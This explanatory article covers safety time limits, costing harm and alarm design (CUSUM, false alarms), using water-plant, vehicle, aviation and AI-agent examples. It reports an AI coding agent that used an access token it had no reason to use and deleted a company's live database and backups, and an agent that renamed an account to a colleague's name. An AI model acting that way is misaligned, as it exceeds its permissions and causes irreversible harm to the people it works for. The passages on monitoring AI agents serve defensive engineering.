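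Köhler and Bertsche propose giving such tests partial credit. In their theoretical example, a test covers 90% of a battery's failures but can act in time during only 60% of each test cycle. Without the test, the chance of a dangerous failure over 8,000 operating hours is about 80%. Treating the test as continuous gives 15%, while their method gives 41%. They say the method has not yet been confirmed. Partial credit seems to reflect fairly how often the test helps, but an engineer still needs other protection against the failures it catches too late.

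### How the alarm setting divides the time in a process plant

In a process plant, the operator's part of the time limit starts only at the alarm, which may come long after the initiating fault. Ed Marszal of Kenexis, a safety consultancy, gives the example of a reactor whose cooling pump fails. The coolant keeps flowing for a while, then the temperature climbs through its normal range, and then the heat has to get through the metal sleeve around the sensor, so minutes may pass before the reading reaches the set point. Marszal sits on the IEC 61511 committee and said in January 2025 that the next version of the standard would replace process safety time with "MERT", which counts only from the set point. (Kenexis expands the abbreviation as "maximum equipment response time" in one place and "maximum event response time" in another, so the new term may need some clarifying too.)

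Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the time left after an alarm by dividing the difference between the alarm setting and the hazardous value by the rate at which the reading changes. They use the equipment's design limit as the hazardous value because the point at which a vessel would burst is uncertain. They then check the estimate with a dynamic simulation, since real processes rarely change at a constant rate.

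They tried this on a distillation unit in a chemical plant. The last column of the table shows how much of the change from normal to the limit remained when the alarm sounded.

| Reading | Normal | Alarm | Limit | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor outlet temperature | 62 °C | 80 °C | 120 °C | 69% |
| Column pressure | 0.6 bar | 0.9 bar | 5.3 bar | 94% |
| Liquid level at the bottom of the column | 33% | 20% | 5% | 54% |

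In all three cases, the time after the alarm was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that an industry guideline recommends as the minimum for a safety alarm, so Akintoye and Harrow did not count these alarms as effective protection. Changing the alarm settings would not have given the operator enough time in every case. The pressure alarm already sounds very early, and if the pressure rose at a steady rate, even an alarm set at the normal pressure would give the operator only about 7% more time.

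At the water plant, the alarm setting matters more. Suppose the chlorine rises steadily from minute 0 and reaches the unsafe level at minute 12. The alarm that sounds at minute 2 is then set one-sixth of the way from the starting level to the unsafe level. If it were set halfway, it would sound at minute 6. The operator takes 6 minutes to stop the pump after the alarm sounds, so the pump would stop at minute 12 and the 4-minute margin would be gone.

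When the response is automatic, each supplier needs to know its own share of the total time. Kenexis usually starts from a general requirement of 10 seconds, with 1 second for the sensor, 1 for the logic and 8 for the valve. The valve gets the most because valves close at about an inch per second. A 30-inch valve may need 30 seconds, which raises the total to 32, and the engineer then has to check that the process allows that much time.

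Kenexis' *Determining Process Safety Time (now MERT) Focus on Fired Heater Applications* recommends "not to exceed" limits based on judgment. Some engineers calculate the available time to a tenth of a second, but the paper warns that the assumptions behind such a figure can make it wrong by orders of magnitude. A rounded-down limit also shows the next engineer that the number is an estimate.

### When no time is left for a person

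The time available for a person to respond is the time limit minus both the time until the signal appears and the time the corrective action needs to take effect. If this isn't longer than a cautious estimate of the time the person needs, the design can't rely on the person as the safeguard, however good the training.

Nuclear regulators also set a minimum time to allow before operators act. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, tells inspectors to expect automatic protection against fast-acting faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes. For slower faults, the plant's designers should ordinarily not count on any operator action in the first 30 minutes after the control room receives the signal. They then add the time needed to carry out the action and check that it would be finished before the safety system must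 start.

The 30 minutes are based on the reasoning that people are most likely to make a mistake right after an event begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms at once. ONR itself says the figure doesn't come from a study of how long operators take. It accepts shorter times if the company running the plant can justify them. For example, it could justify a shorter time for a crane driver, who is already at the controls, has few faults to tell apart, and always responds by stopping the crane.

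ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, a 2026 draft, keeps the 30 minutes but counts them "from the fault". If an alarm came 10 minutes after a fault, the operator would have 20 minutes from the alarm under this wording and 30 under the 2024 guide. The consultation on the draft closed in September, and ONR expects to publish the final version in December 2026, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

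The water plant's operator has 10 minutes between the alarm and unsafe water. Manual shutdown passed Bainbridge's rough test but would fail the reactor rule. It would also be hard to justify as an exception, because the operator first has to work out what is wrong, which a crane driver hardly needs to do.

When the time is too short for a person to respond, the designer can automate the response, slow the hazard down or remove it. At the water plant, a cutoff with its own chlorine sensor could stop the pump, leaving the operator to find the cause and restart dosing. Doubling the volume of water that the chlorine mixes into would roughly double the 12 minutes. A pump too small to overdose the water even at full speed would remove this hazard, although it might not supply enough chlorine on days of high demand.

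Software companies can use the same options. In April 2026, an AI coding agent misread a routine task and deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the company's founder traced the deletion to a single request to Railway, which hosted the data. Nobody could have noticed the request, understood it and stopped it in nine seconds.

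Railway responded by slowing the hazard down. As Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains, deletions that come in through its programming interface can now be undone for 48 hours. For permanent loss of the data, the time limit has gone from seconds to two days. For loss of service it is presumably still close to zero, because a deleted database stops working at once even if someone can restore it later. (Railway did recover PocketOS's data, according to Abdelwahab, who wrote the company's account of the incident.)

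### Hazards that nobody listed

The derivation depends on knowing the hazards in advance. Before April, an engineer at Railway might reasonably have set the time limit for an accidental deletion at 48 hours, because the dashboard let users undo deletions for that long. But the agent found a long-lived access token on a developer's machine and used an older route that had no such window, so the real limit was seconds.

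The time limit is the shortest time on the list, so leaving out a situation can make the limit too long but never too short. In this respect, an incomplete list is worse than the simplified steering formula, whose error happened to be in the safe direction.

It seems possible to write a fairly complete list for a road vehicle, because a vehicle can do only a few things wrong: speed up, slow down or turn when it shouldn't, or fail to do so when it should. This is harder for software. Before Cloudflare's outage, few analysts would have listed a change to database permissions as a way to disrupt web traffic around the world. It is harder still for AI agents, because an agent with a command line, a web browser and somebody's passwords can combine them in ways that nobody has thought of.

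The onset of the PocketOS failure could also be placed at the moment the agent misread its task, picked up a token it had no reason to use, or sent the request. The nine seconds cover only the deletion. A monitor that reacted when the agent picked up the token might have had more time, but only if someone had decided beforehand that this should trigger an alarm.

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by setting the limit for an action instead of for each possible cause. Railway's 48 hours now apply to every deletion, whether it comes from an agent, a script or an employee, so nobody has to predict why it might happen. The same approach would work for payments, which a bank can hold for a day. It doesn't work for an email, which can do harm as soon as someone reads it, or for a series of steps that each look harmless. In those cases, the specification should list the time limit as unknown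 and require a person's approval before the agent acts, although a reviewer who sees one harmless-looking step at a time may well approve them all.

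## Putting a cost on the harm while a failure lasts

Engineers can compare the drifting sensor's 348 minutes past the time limit with other failures, or with the price of a better sensor, by either sorting harm into ordered classes or converting it into money.

### Sorting harm into classes

ISO 26262 rates a hazard in a particular driving situation on three scales. Severity goes from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure goes from E0 to E4 and measures how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation. Controllability goes from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). In a study of automated buses, the Federal Transit Administration points out that a higher controllability rating means a higher risk that the operator can't control the outcome.

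Engineers then look up the three ratings in a table to get an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and determines how strict the design process must be. If no rating is zero, the table gives the same result as adding the three digits. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total gives "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, used the table to rate failures of a generic lane-centering system. In one case, the system steers too little at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, the driver isn't paying attention, and the car hits a rigid object beside the road. NHTSA rated this S3, E4 and C3, which gives D. If the driver could easily steer back (C1), the same failure would get only B.

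Time affects the controllability rating because ISO defines controllability as people's ability to avoid harm through "timely reactions". NHTSA cited one study in which disengaged drivers steered about 0.7 seconds after a warning, and others in which drivers needed about 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. An analyst who trusted the first figure could reasonably rate the lane failure as more controllable than one who trusted the second.

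In aviation, the class determines how often a failure may happen. The US regulator's guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), has five classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly more work, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
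| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

Each step in severity above minor lowers the allowed frequency by a factor of 100. At the limit for catastrophic failures, a fleet that flies 3 million hours a year would average one about every 330 years. FAA rules also require manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical, because one more failure may be enough to make an unnoticed one catastrophic.

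Severity classes work well for deciding how careful to be, but nobody can add them up or use them to work out whether finding a failure five minutes sooner is worth $20,000. The US military's safety standard defines severity partly in money. Its top category, reproduced in slides from NDIA, a defense industry association, includes a death or any financial loss above $10 million.

### A price for small risks

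The usual way to express deaths in money is the value of a statistical life. The current figure is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date.

The name "value of a statistical life" is unfortunate because the figure measures the value of reductions in risk, not of life as such, as Trottenberg and Rivkin (2013) explain in *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their yearly risk of death by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the change would prevent one expected death among them, so their value of a statistical life is $10 million.

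Economists mostly infer the price of safety from wages, by estimating how much more employers have to pay for riskier jobs, because safety isn't sold by itself. The department found 15 wage studies that used a complete census of US workplace deaths. It dropped six and averaged the estimates from the other nine, which ranged from $7.2 million to $12.8 million in 2012 dollars. The average was $9.1 million, and growth in prices and real incomes has since raised it to $14.2 million.

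The department considered the results of two of the six dropped studies, $21.7 million and $36.2 million, implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average to about $12.7 million, so the figure depends a good deal on that judgment. Trottenberg and Rivkin ask analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million, which would be roughly $8 million and $20 million today if they grew in proportion.

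To get from this figure to a harm per minute, suppose that each minute of unsafe water at the plant reaches 3,500 people and gives each a one-in-10-million chance of dying. That makes 0.00035 expected deaths per minute, or about $5,000. This harm per minute is the cost rate, and it is counted from the time limit until containment. At this rate, the drifting sensor's 348 minutes cost $1.74 million. All of these numbers are illustrative, and they leave out illness, which in a real overdose might well matter more than deaths.

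### How harm grows with time

A single cost rate assumes that every minute does the same harm. Often it doesn't.

| Shape of the harm | Example | What a faster response saves once harm has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | The utility has to warn the whole town as soon as any unsafe water leaves the plant | Nothing more |
| Steady growth | People drink unsafe water at a constant rate | The same amount for each minute |
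| Accelerating growth | An AI agent passes wrong data to other agents, which pass it on | More for each minute, the longer the failure has lasted |
| Irreversible loss | Someone dies, or a payment goes to a thief | Only further losses |

Harm that grows steadily is the easiest to work with, and some real losses come close to this pattern. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost money by the minute in 2012 while its software kept placing faulty orders. Irreversibility is a separate property, since harm of any of the other three shapes can be permanent.

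In the last column, "response" means containment. Restoring normal service faster after containment saves only the cost of the lost service.

The electricity industry has estimated such curves. NREL's *New Customer Damage Function Calculator Estimates Costs of an Electric Grid Outage* describes a free tool that estimates what outages of different lengths would cost a particular facility. For Berkeley Lab's *ICE Calculator 2* (2026), researchers pooled surveys in which utilities' customers reported what interruptions cost them. An engineer at a water plant could survey customers the same way about lost service, but they are less likely to know what a minute of overdosed water does to them.

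Restoring an AI agent to an earlier state often isn't enough to recover from a failure. Wang and colleagues found that it would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs they examined. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring the agent also doesn't undo what it has already done to other systems. In one run, an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent would have ended the waiting but left the account with the wrong name. A reset can even add to the harm, because a restored agent may send the same payment again.

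### The expected cost of one failure

With a constant cost rate c, a handling time T and a time limit L, the expected cost of a failure is

expected cost = c × E[max(0, T − L)]

where E means the average over all failures. The expression in brackets is the overrun, the number of minutes by which a failure outlasts its time limit. It is zero for a failure that the operator contains in time.

So far, the water plant's operator has always stopped the pump at minute 8. Suppose instead that the handling time follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Most responses then take a similar time, but a few take much longer. Let the median be 8 minutes and the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, be 0.6. These numbers are also illustrative. In the calculation, Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

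1. The mean handling time is 8 × e^(0.6²/2) = 9.6 minutes, which is inside the 12-minute limit.
2. The limit lies d = ln(12/8)/0.6 = 0.676 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale. The share of failures that overrun it is 1 − Φ(0.676), or 25%.
3. The expected overrun is 9.58 × Φ(0.6 − 0.676) − 12 × 0.25 = 4.5 − 3.0 = 1.5 minutes.
4. At $5,000 a minute, the expected cost is about $7,500 per failure.

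Anyone who compared only the mean response time with the limit would have expected no harm. The mean is misleading here because quick responses don't make up for slow ones. An operator who stops the pump at minute 5 is 7 minutes inside the limit, but that doesn't reduce the harm when a later response exceeds it.

The failures that overrun do so by about 6 minutes on average and cost about $30,000 each. The longest ones account for much of the total. Only about 3% of failures last more than 24 minutes, but they cause 43% of the expected cost. With one failure a week, that is fewer than two a year, so a plant could go months without seeing the kind of failure that costs it the most. (The distribution isn't perfect at the other end either. It puts about 1% of handling times below 2 minutes, before the alarm has sounded. This hardly affects the cost.)

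Making responses more consistent can therefore save more than making the typical response faster. Reducing the median from 8 minutes to 7 with the same spread would lower the expected cost from $7,500 to about $5,000. Keeping the median at 8 minutes and reducing σ to 0.4 would lower it to about $2,400. Reducing the spread may be harder, because it requires finding out why some responses take half an hour.

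With the same handling times, how the harm depends on the length of the overrun can matter even more. If any overrun cost a flat $30,000, the expected cost would again be about $7,500, but an operator who had already missed the limit would have nothing to gain by hurrying. If the harm grew with the square of the overrun, so that one minute cost $5,000, two cost $20,000 and three cost $45,000, the expected cost would be about $100,000 per failure.

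### Counting false alarms and needless shutdowns

Minimizing the cost of overruns alone would lead to absurd results. A plant that stopped its pump at every flicker of the sensor would never overdose the water, and would hardly ever treat it either. The figure to minimize is the total over a year:

total cost = failures × expected cost per failure + false alarms × cost of each + needless shutdowns × cost of each + cost of the monitoring

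The water plant has 52 failures a year, so the first term is about $390,000. A more sensitive alarm that took a minute off the median handling time would save about $130,000 of this. If a needless shutdown costs $4,000 in lost service and staff time, 33 extra shutdowns a year would cancel that saving, even if false alarms that don't lead to a shutdown cost nothing.

Some of these costs are hard to foresee. Bus manufacturers and transit agencies told the Federal Transit Administration that frequent false alarms reduce drivers' trust in an automated system. Needless braking can also injure people on a bus, because many passengers are standing and few wear seat belts. A false alarm can therefore cause the kind of harm the alarm is meant to prevent, and the analyst has to cost that harm at the same rate.

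### Stakes and failure budgets in AI systems

Recent work on AI agents mostly sorts harm into classes. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the need for detection on three factors: the stakes of an agent's actions, how easily people can reverse them, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design enables it to do. Stakes range from low, as in summarizing a document, to high, as in changing critical code. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible, while actions in a test environment count as reversible. An agent that chooses its own tools and keeps a memory between sessions needs more monitoring than one that follows a fixed workflow.

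The stakes correspond roughly to ISO's severity scale, but ISO has no separate scale for reversibility. Rating reversibility separately makes sense for software, because the same action can be permanent on one system and easy to undo on another. For example, Railway now has a 48-hour window in which a deletion can be undone. If an action is irreversible, a monitor has to detect the problem before the action happens, so one that flags a payment even a second after it goes out has failed.

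Partnership on AI also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, though it doesn't have to. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the extra computing for one set of safety checks from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what looked risky. Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to decide how closely to monitor each agent by the risk it poses, and complain that engineering budgets usually decide it now. The total-cost formula supports their recommendation, because a dollar of monitoring saves most where the cost rate is high and long overruns are likely.

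*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sets failure budgets, each of which is the highest acceptable number of weighted failures per 1,000 requests. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The budget is 1 for decisions about credit or medical triage, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. To find how much of its budget a system has used, a team divides the system's weighted failures per 1,000 requests by the budget.

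Bajaj's worked example contains a mistake. A credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical failure and one high-severity failure, so the weighted total is 5. That is 0.05 per 1,000 requests, or 5% of the budget. The paper's table shows 50% and gives the system's status as "warning", but under the paper's formula and thresholds the system is healthy.

The weights also seem too close together. A critical failure counts only six times as much as a low-severity one, whereas the FAA lowers the allowed frequency a hundredfold for each step in severity. A team could spend most of its effort on small failures and still appear to be managing its budget well.

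The budget has no term for how long a failure lasts. If the water plant counted its 52 prompt stops as low severity and its drifting sensor as critical, the prompt stops would account for 26 of the 29 weighted failures, although no one drank unsafe water because of them. For a chatbot, the count may partly reflect duration, because longer failures usually spoil more requests, but only if somebody finds those requests. Of the 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Bajaj partly addresses this by requiring teams with the strictest budget to ensure their monitoring can detect failures at that rate.

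### Objections to pricing harm

Some harms have no accepted price. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, and there is no standard figure for the cost of each minute. Even the value of a statistical life has limits. Trottenberg and Rivkin assume that people would pay in proportion to the risk, but say this assumption fails for large risks, when the payment would take up much of a person's income. The figure therefore can't be used to decide how much to spend on rescuing someone in immediate danger.

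A decision often doesn't need an exact price. Suppose an automatic cutoff costs $100,000 a year and would prevent all the overruns from the water plant's weekly failure, which total about 78 minutes a year. The cutoff is worth buying if a minute of unsafe water does more than about $1,300 of harm. People who disagree on whether that harm is $3,000 or $10,000 a minute can still agree to buy it. Where even a rough range is impossible, listing the harm separately is more honest than entering it as zero.

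A second objection is that an average does not show who bears the harm. The houses nearest the water plant get the overdosed water first, so short overruns always affect the same few streets. Prices based on what people would pay can make this worse, since poorer people can pay less. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, the average value of a statistical life is $107,000 in lower-income countries and $6.4 million in upper-income ones. A company that used local values could justify detecting the same failure much more slowly in a poor country than in a rich one.

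The US Department of Transportation avoids this within the United States by using one value for everyone, whatever their age or income. It also asks analysts to point out when a measure particularly affects infants, disabled passengers or the elderly. Another option is to give more weight to harm that falls on poorer people. A revision of the federal rules for cost-benefit analysis included such weights. Viscusi, an economist who wrote or co-wrote at least four of the nine wage studies behind the department's figure, called them the most problematic part of the revision. An engineer seems better off using a single value with a separate breakdown of who is harmed, because readers can then apply their own weights.

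The third objection is that a tiny chance of catastrophe can dominate the sum. Suppose each failure at the water plant had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. This would add $10,000 to the expected cost of a failure, more than the $7,500 from ordinary overruns. If the chance were one in 10 million, it would add only $1,000. The result would depend mainly on a guess, since operators can't tell from the plant's records which chance is right. At one failure a week, a million failures would take about 19,000 years.

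The FAA generally doesn't accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough, because the inputs are too uncertain. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is thought to be. Engineers can apply such rules first and then minimize the expected cost among the designs that pass. If unsafe water could kill several people, the water plant's present design would not pass these rules, because one drifting sensor gives false readings to both the controller and the alarm. The plant would need a second, independent sensor, whatever cost engineers assign to a minute of unsafe water.

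## Setting alarms: faster detection against more false alarms

If the water plant installs a second sensor, its engineers will have to decide how far the chlorine reading must rise before an alarm sounds. Readings fluctuate even when nothing is wrong. The closer the alarm is set to the normal reading, the sooner it catches an overdose, but the more often it goes off for harmless fluctuations. Detection time therefore depends partly on where the engineers set the alarm, and anyone who reports it should also report how often false alarms occur.

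Two averages describe the tradeoff between detection speed and false alarms. The mean time between false alarms is how long the alarm runs, on average, before it goes off when nothing is wrong. The mean detection delay is the same as the mean time to detect. Engineers can measure both in minutes or in observations.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off with a simulated stream of random numbers. At the 500th number, the average rises by a tenth of the standard deviation, which is too little to see on a plot. An alarm with a threshold of 2 detected the change 60 numbers later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it gave a false alarm at the 112th number.

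### Adding up the evidence

The simplest alarm judges each observation separately. This works for large changes but wastes information about small ones, because several slightly odd readings in a row can mean more than one very odd reading. The cumulative-sum procedure, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running score instead:

1. Write down how likely each possible observation is in normal operation, and how likely it would be after the failure that the alarm should catch.
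2. For each new observation, divide the second probability by the first and take the natural logarithm. The result, the log-likelihood ratio, is positive if the observation is more likely after the failure.
3. Add the result to the score.
4. If the score is below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Sound the alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

Without the reset, months of normal operation would build up a large negative score, and a new failure would have to cancel all of it before the alarm could sound.

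Page had no proof that CUSUM was the best method. Lorden gave the first one in 1971, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024). He compared the worst-case average delays of all procedures with at least a given mean time between false alarms, and showed that CUSUM's delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become very rare. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) reports that Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. Other measures can favor other procedures. For example, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure can have a shorter average delay when the change comes long after monitoring began. The basic proofs assume that the observations are independent and that the engineer knows their probabilities before and after the change.

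### An error rate that rises from 1% to 5%

Suppose someone checks the outputs of an AI system, and normally 1% of them are wrong. The alarm should catch a rise to 5%. A wrong output is five times as likely after the rise, so it adds ln 5 = 1.609 to the score. A correct output adds ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.0412, so about 39 correct outputs cancel the effect of one wrong output.

After the rise, the score gains on average

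0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.0412 = 0.041 per check.

The unit is the nat, the unit of evidence that goes with natural logarithms. Before the rise, the score loses 0.025 per check on average, so it stays near zero. When false alarms are rare, the delay is approximately

mean detection delay ≈ ln(mean checks between false alarms) / evidence per check.

With one false alarm per 10,000 checks, the detection delay is 9.21/0.0413, or about 223 checks. With one per 100,000, it is about 279. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 56 checks because the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of checks per false alarm.

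This first-order approximation overstates the delay here. A closer calculation, which allows for the resets and for the score jumping past the threshold, gives about 110 checks instead of 223 and about 165 instead of 279. The difference between the two cases is still about 55 checks, so the formula is better for estimating the extra delay from making false alarms rarer than for predicting the total delay.

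### Checking 1 output in 100

The formula gives the delay as a number of checks, so the number of outputs produced during the delay depends on the fraction that someone checks. If the system produces 1,000 outputs an hour and someone checks them all, 223 checks take 13 minutes, and about 11 of those outputs are wrong. If someone checks 1 in 100, 223 checks take 22 hours, and the system produces 22,300 outputs in that time, about 1,100 of them wrong.

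A lower threshold can't make up for checking only 1 output in 100. Allowing ten times as many false alarms, one per 1,000 checks, would shorten the delay only to about 167 checks, or 16,700 outputs. Checking 2 outputs in 100 would halve the delay. A company whose staff review a small share of an AI system's work will usually gain more by reviewing more of it than by making the alarm more sensitive.

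### Choosing how many false alarms to accept

We can find the best false-alarm rate by adding up costs, as in the total-cost formula for the water plant. Let *a* be the cost of one false alarm, *c* the cost of each check's delay after onset, *N* the average number of checks between failures, *D* the evidence per check and *γ* the mean number of checks between false alarms. The total cost per check is then

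(c × ln γ) / (D × N) + a/γ,

and it is lowest when γ = a × D × N / c.

For example, suppose a false alarm costs $200 of staff time and a failure occurs once every 100,000 checks. Each check of delay lets through 0.04 extra wrong outputs at $250 each, so it costs $10. With these costs, which are also illustrative, the best setting is one false alarm in about 83,000 checks. The calculation depends only on how the delay changes with γ, which the approximation predicts well.

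It also assumes that harm starts at onset and grows steadily. At the water plant, though, a slower alarm does no harm until the delay uses up the 4-minute margin.

### When the alarm doesn't fit the failure

A CUSUM can be slow to detect a failure smaller than the one it was designed for. If the error rate rises only to 2%, the score in our example still falls by 0.008 per check on average, so the alarm sounds only when several errors happen to occur close together. With the threshold set for one false alarm per 10,000 checks, this takes roughly 900 checks, compared with about 110 for a rise to 5%. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on AI agents that reuse earlier reasoning, cites a theorem that the delay is infinite in such cases, but points to a questionable step in the proof. With a fixed threshold, the delay is finite but grows exponentially with the threshold. Engineers should therefore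 design for the smallest rise that matters to them.

The score may also capture little of the available evidence. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the theory to language models that start making things up partway through an answer. The test data were 2,700 answers, 943 of which contained at least one invented passage. With one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The better detectors caught fewer than a third of cases, and in those they took an average of 11 to 13 tokens, about the length of an average invented passage. Including misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detector's score, which captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the data.

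Even the false-alarm rate in this test would be too high for most uses. An answer had about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means about one per sound answer. Itkin estimates that limiting false alarms to 1% of sound answers would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens.

The right threshold also depends on what is normal for the system. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested CUSUM alarms on 2,823 runs of AI agents. The alarms used records such as the agent's actions, their timing and the text it produced. When Dubey set the threshold on agents that ran one language model and applied it to agents that ran another, the alarm went off in 75% of the healthy runs. Resetting the threshold on healthy runs of the second model made the alarm useful again. Normal operation can also change while the alarm is running. *Sequential statistical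 inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists shifts in prompts, users and source documents as reasons to monitor a language model after release. Some of these shifts are harmless, but an alarm with an old baseline may still go off.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

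| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies the pedestrian as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
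| 0.02 | The operator, who had been looking down at a phone, begins to steer |

Uber said it added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over. But the car didn't alert the operator when the suppression began, and it traveled about 19 meters during that second. Even then, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely, which it no longer could.

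A larger delay came earlier, when Uber's software took 4.4 seconds from the first radar detection to determine that a collision was imminent. Each time the software changed the pedestrian's classification, it discarded the record of where the pedestrian had been, so it could not predict the path correctly. A CUSUM, by contrast, resets its score only when the evidence favors normal operation. The software also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

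Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed that December. It shortened the suppression and then removed it, and let the car brake hard even if this would only soften an impact. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian might cross mid-block. Uber also stopped disabling Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the pedestrian.

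Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash, so this doesn't show how many false alarms there would have been at the old speed. The result is still plausible, because better tracking can reduce both late detections and false alarms, while moving a threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

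Eight days after the crash, Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test. The NTSB later recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which had been voluntary, and that NHTSA evaluate them. It also recommended that Arizona review a company's application before allowing it to test. When the NTSB published its report in 2019, neither requirement was in place. The recommendations cover operator monitoring and plans to prevent crashes, but set no limit on detection time or false alarms.

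### Alarm floods and lost trust

An operator in a control room may be responsible for hundreds of alarms, so the total rate matters as well as the rate of each one. Two widely used sources of guidance are ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm systems in the process industries, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings together targets from these and the matching international standard:

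| Measure for one operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood starts when more than 10 alarms arrive in 10 minutes and ends when the rate falls below 5 in 10 minutes. The target of one alarm per 10 minutes reflects the time an operator is expected to need to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. In HPOG's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), which summarizes EEMUA's benchmarks, more than 100 alarms in 10 minutes will probably make the operator abandon the alarm system. (These figures come from before EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of the guide.)

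The target also limits how sensitive each alarm can be. If a console has 500 alarms and each gives a false alarm every 3.5 days on average, the operator gets about one false alarm every 10 minutes, which is enough to use up the whole target.

Correct alarms can cause a flood too, because one fault may push many readings out of range. In 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Alarms kept sounding for the next five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?* from HSE, the British safety regulator. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* puts the rate at one every 2 to 3 seconds. Several operators did not notice that a vessel was filling with liquid. In the last 11 minutes before it overflowed and the plant exploded, two operators received 275 alarms. Faster alarms would not have helped them, because even an equal split gave each operator 125 per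 10 minutes, above the level at which HPOG expects operators to give up on the system.

False alarms also make people less willing to respond. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, a study of monitors in four adult intensive care units, cites earlier research in which 86% to 99.5% of patient monitor alarms were false. Nurses had to respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and some ignored alarms or turned them off inappropriately.

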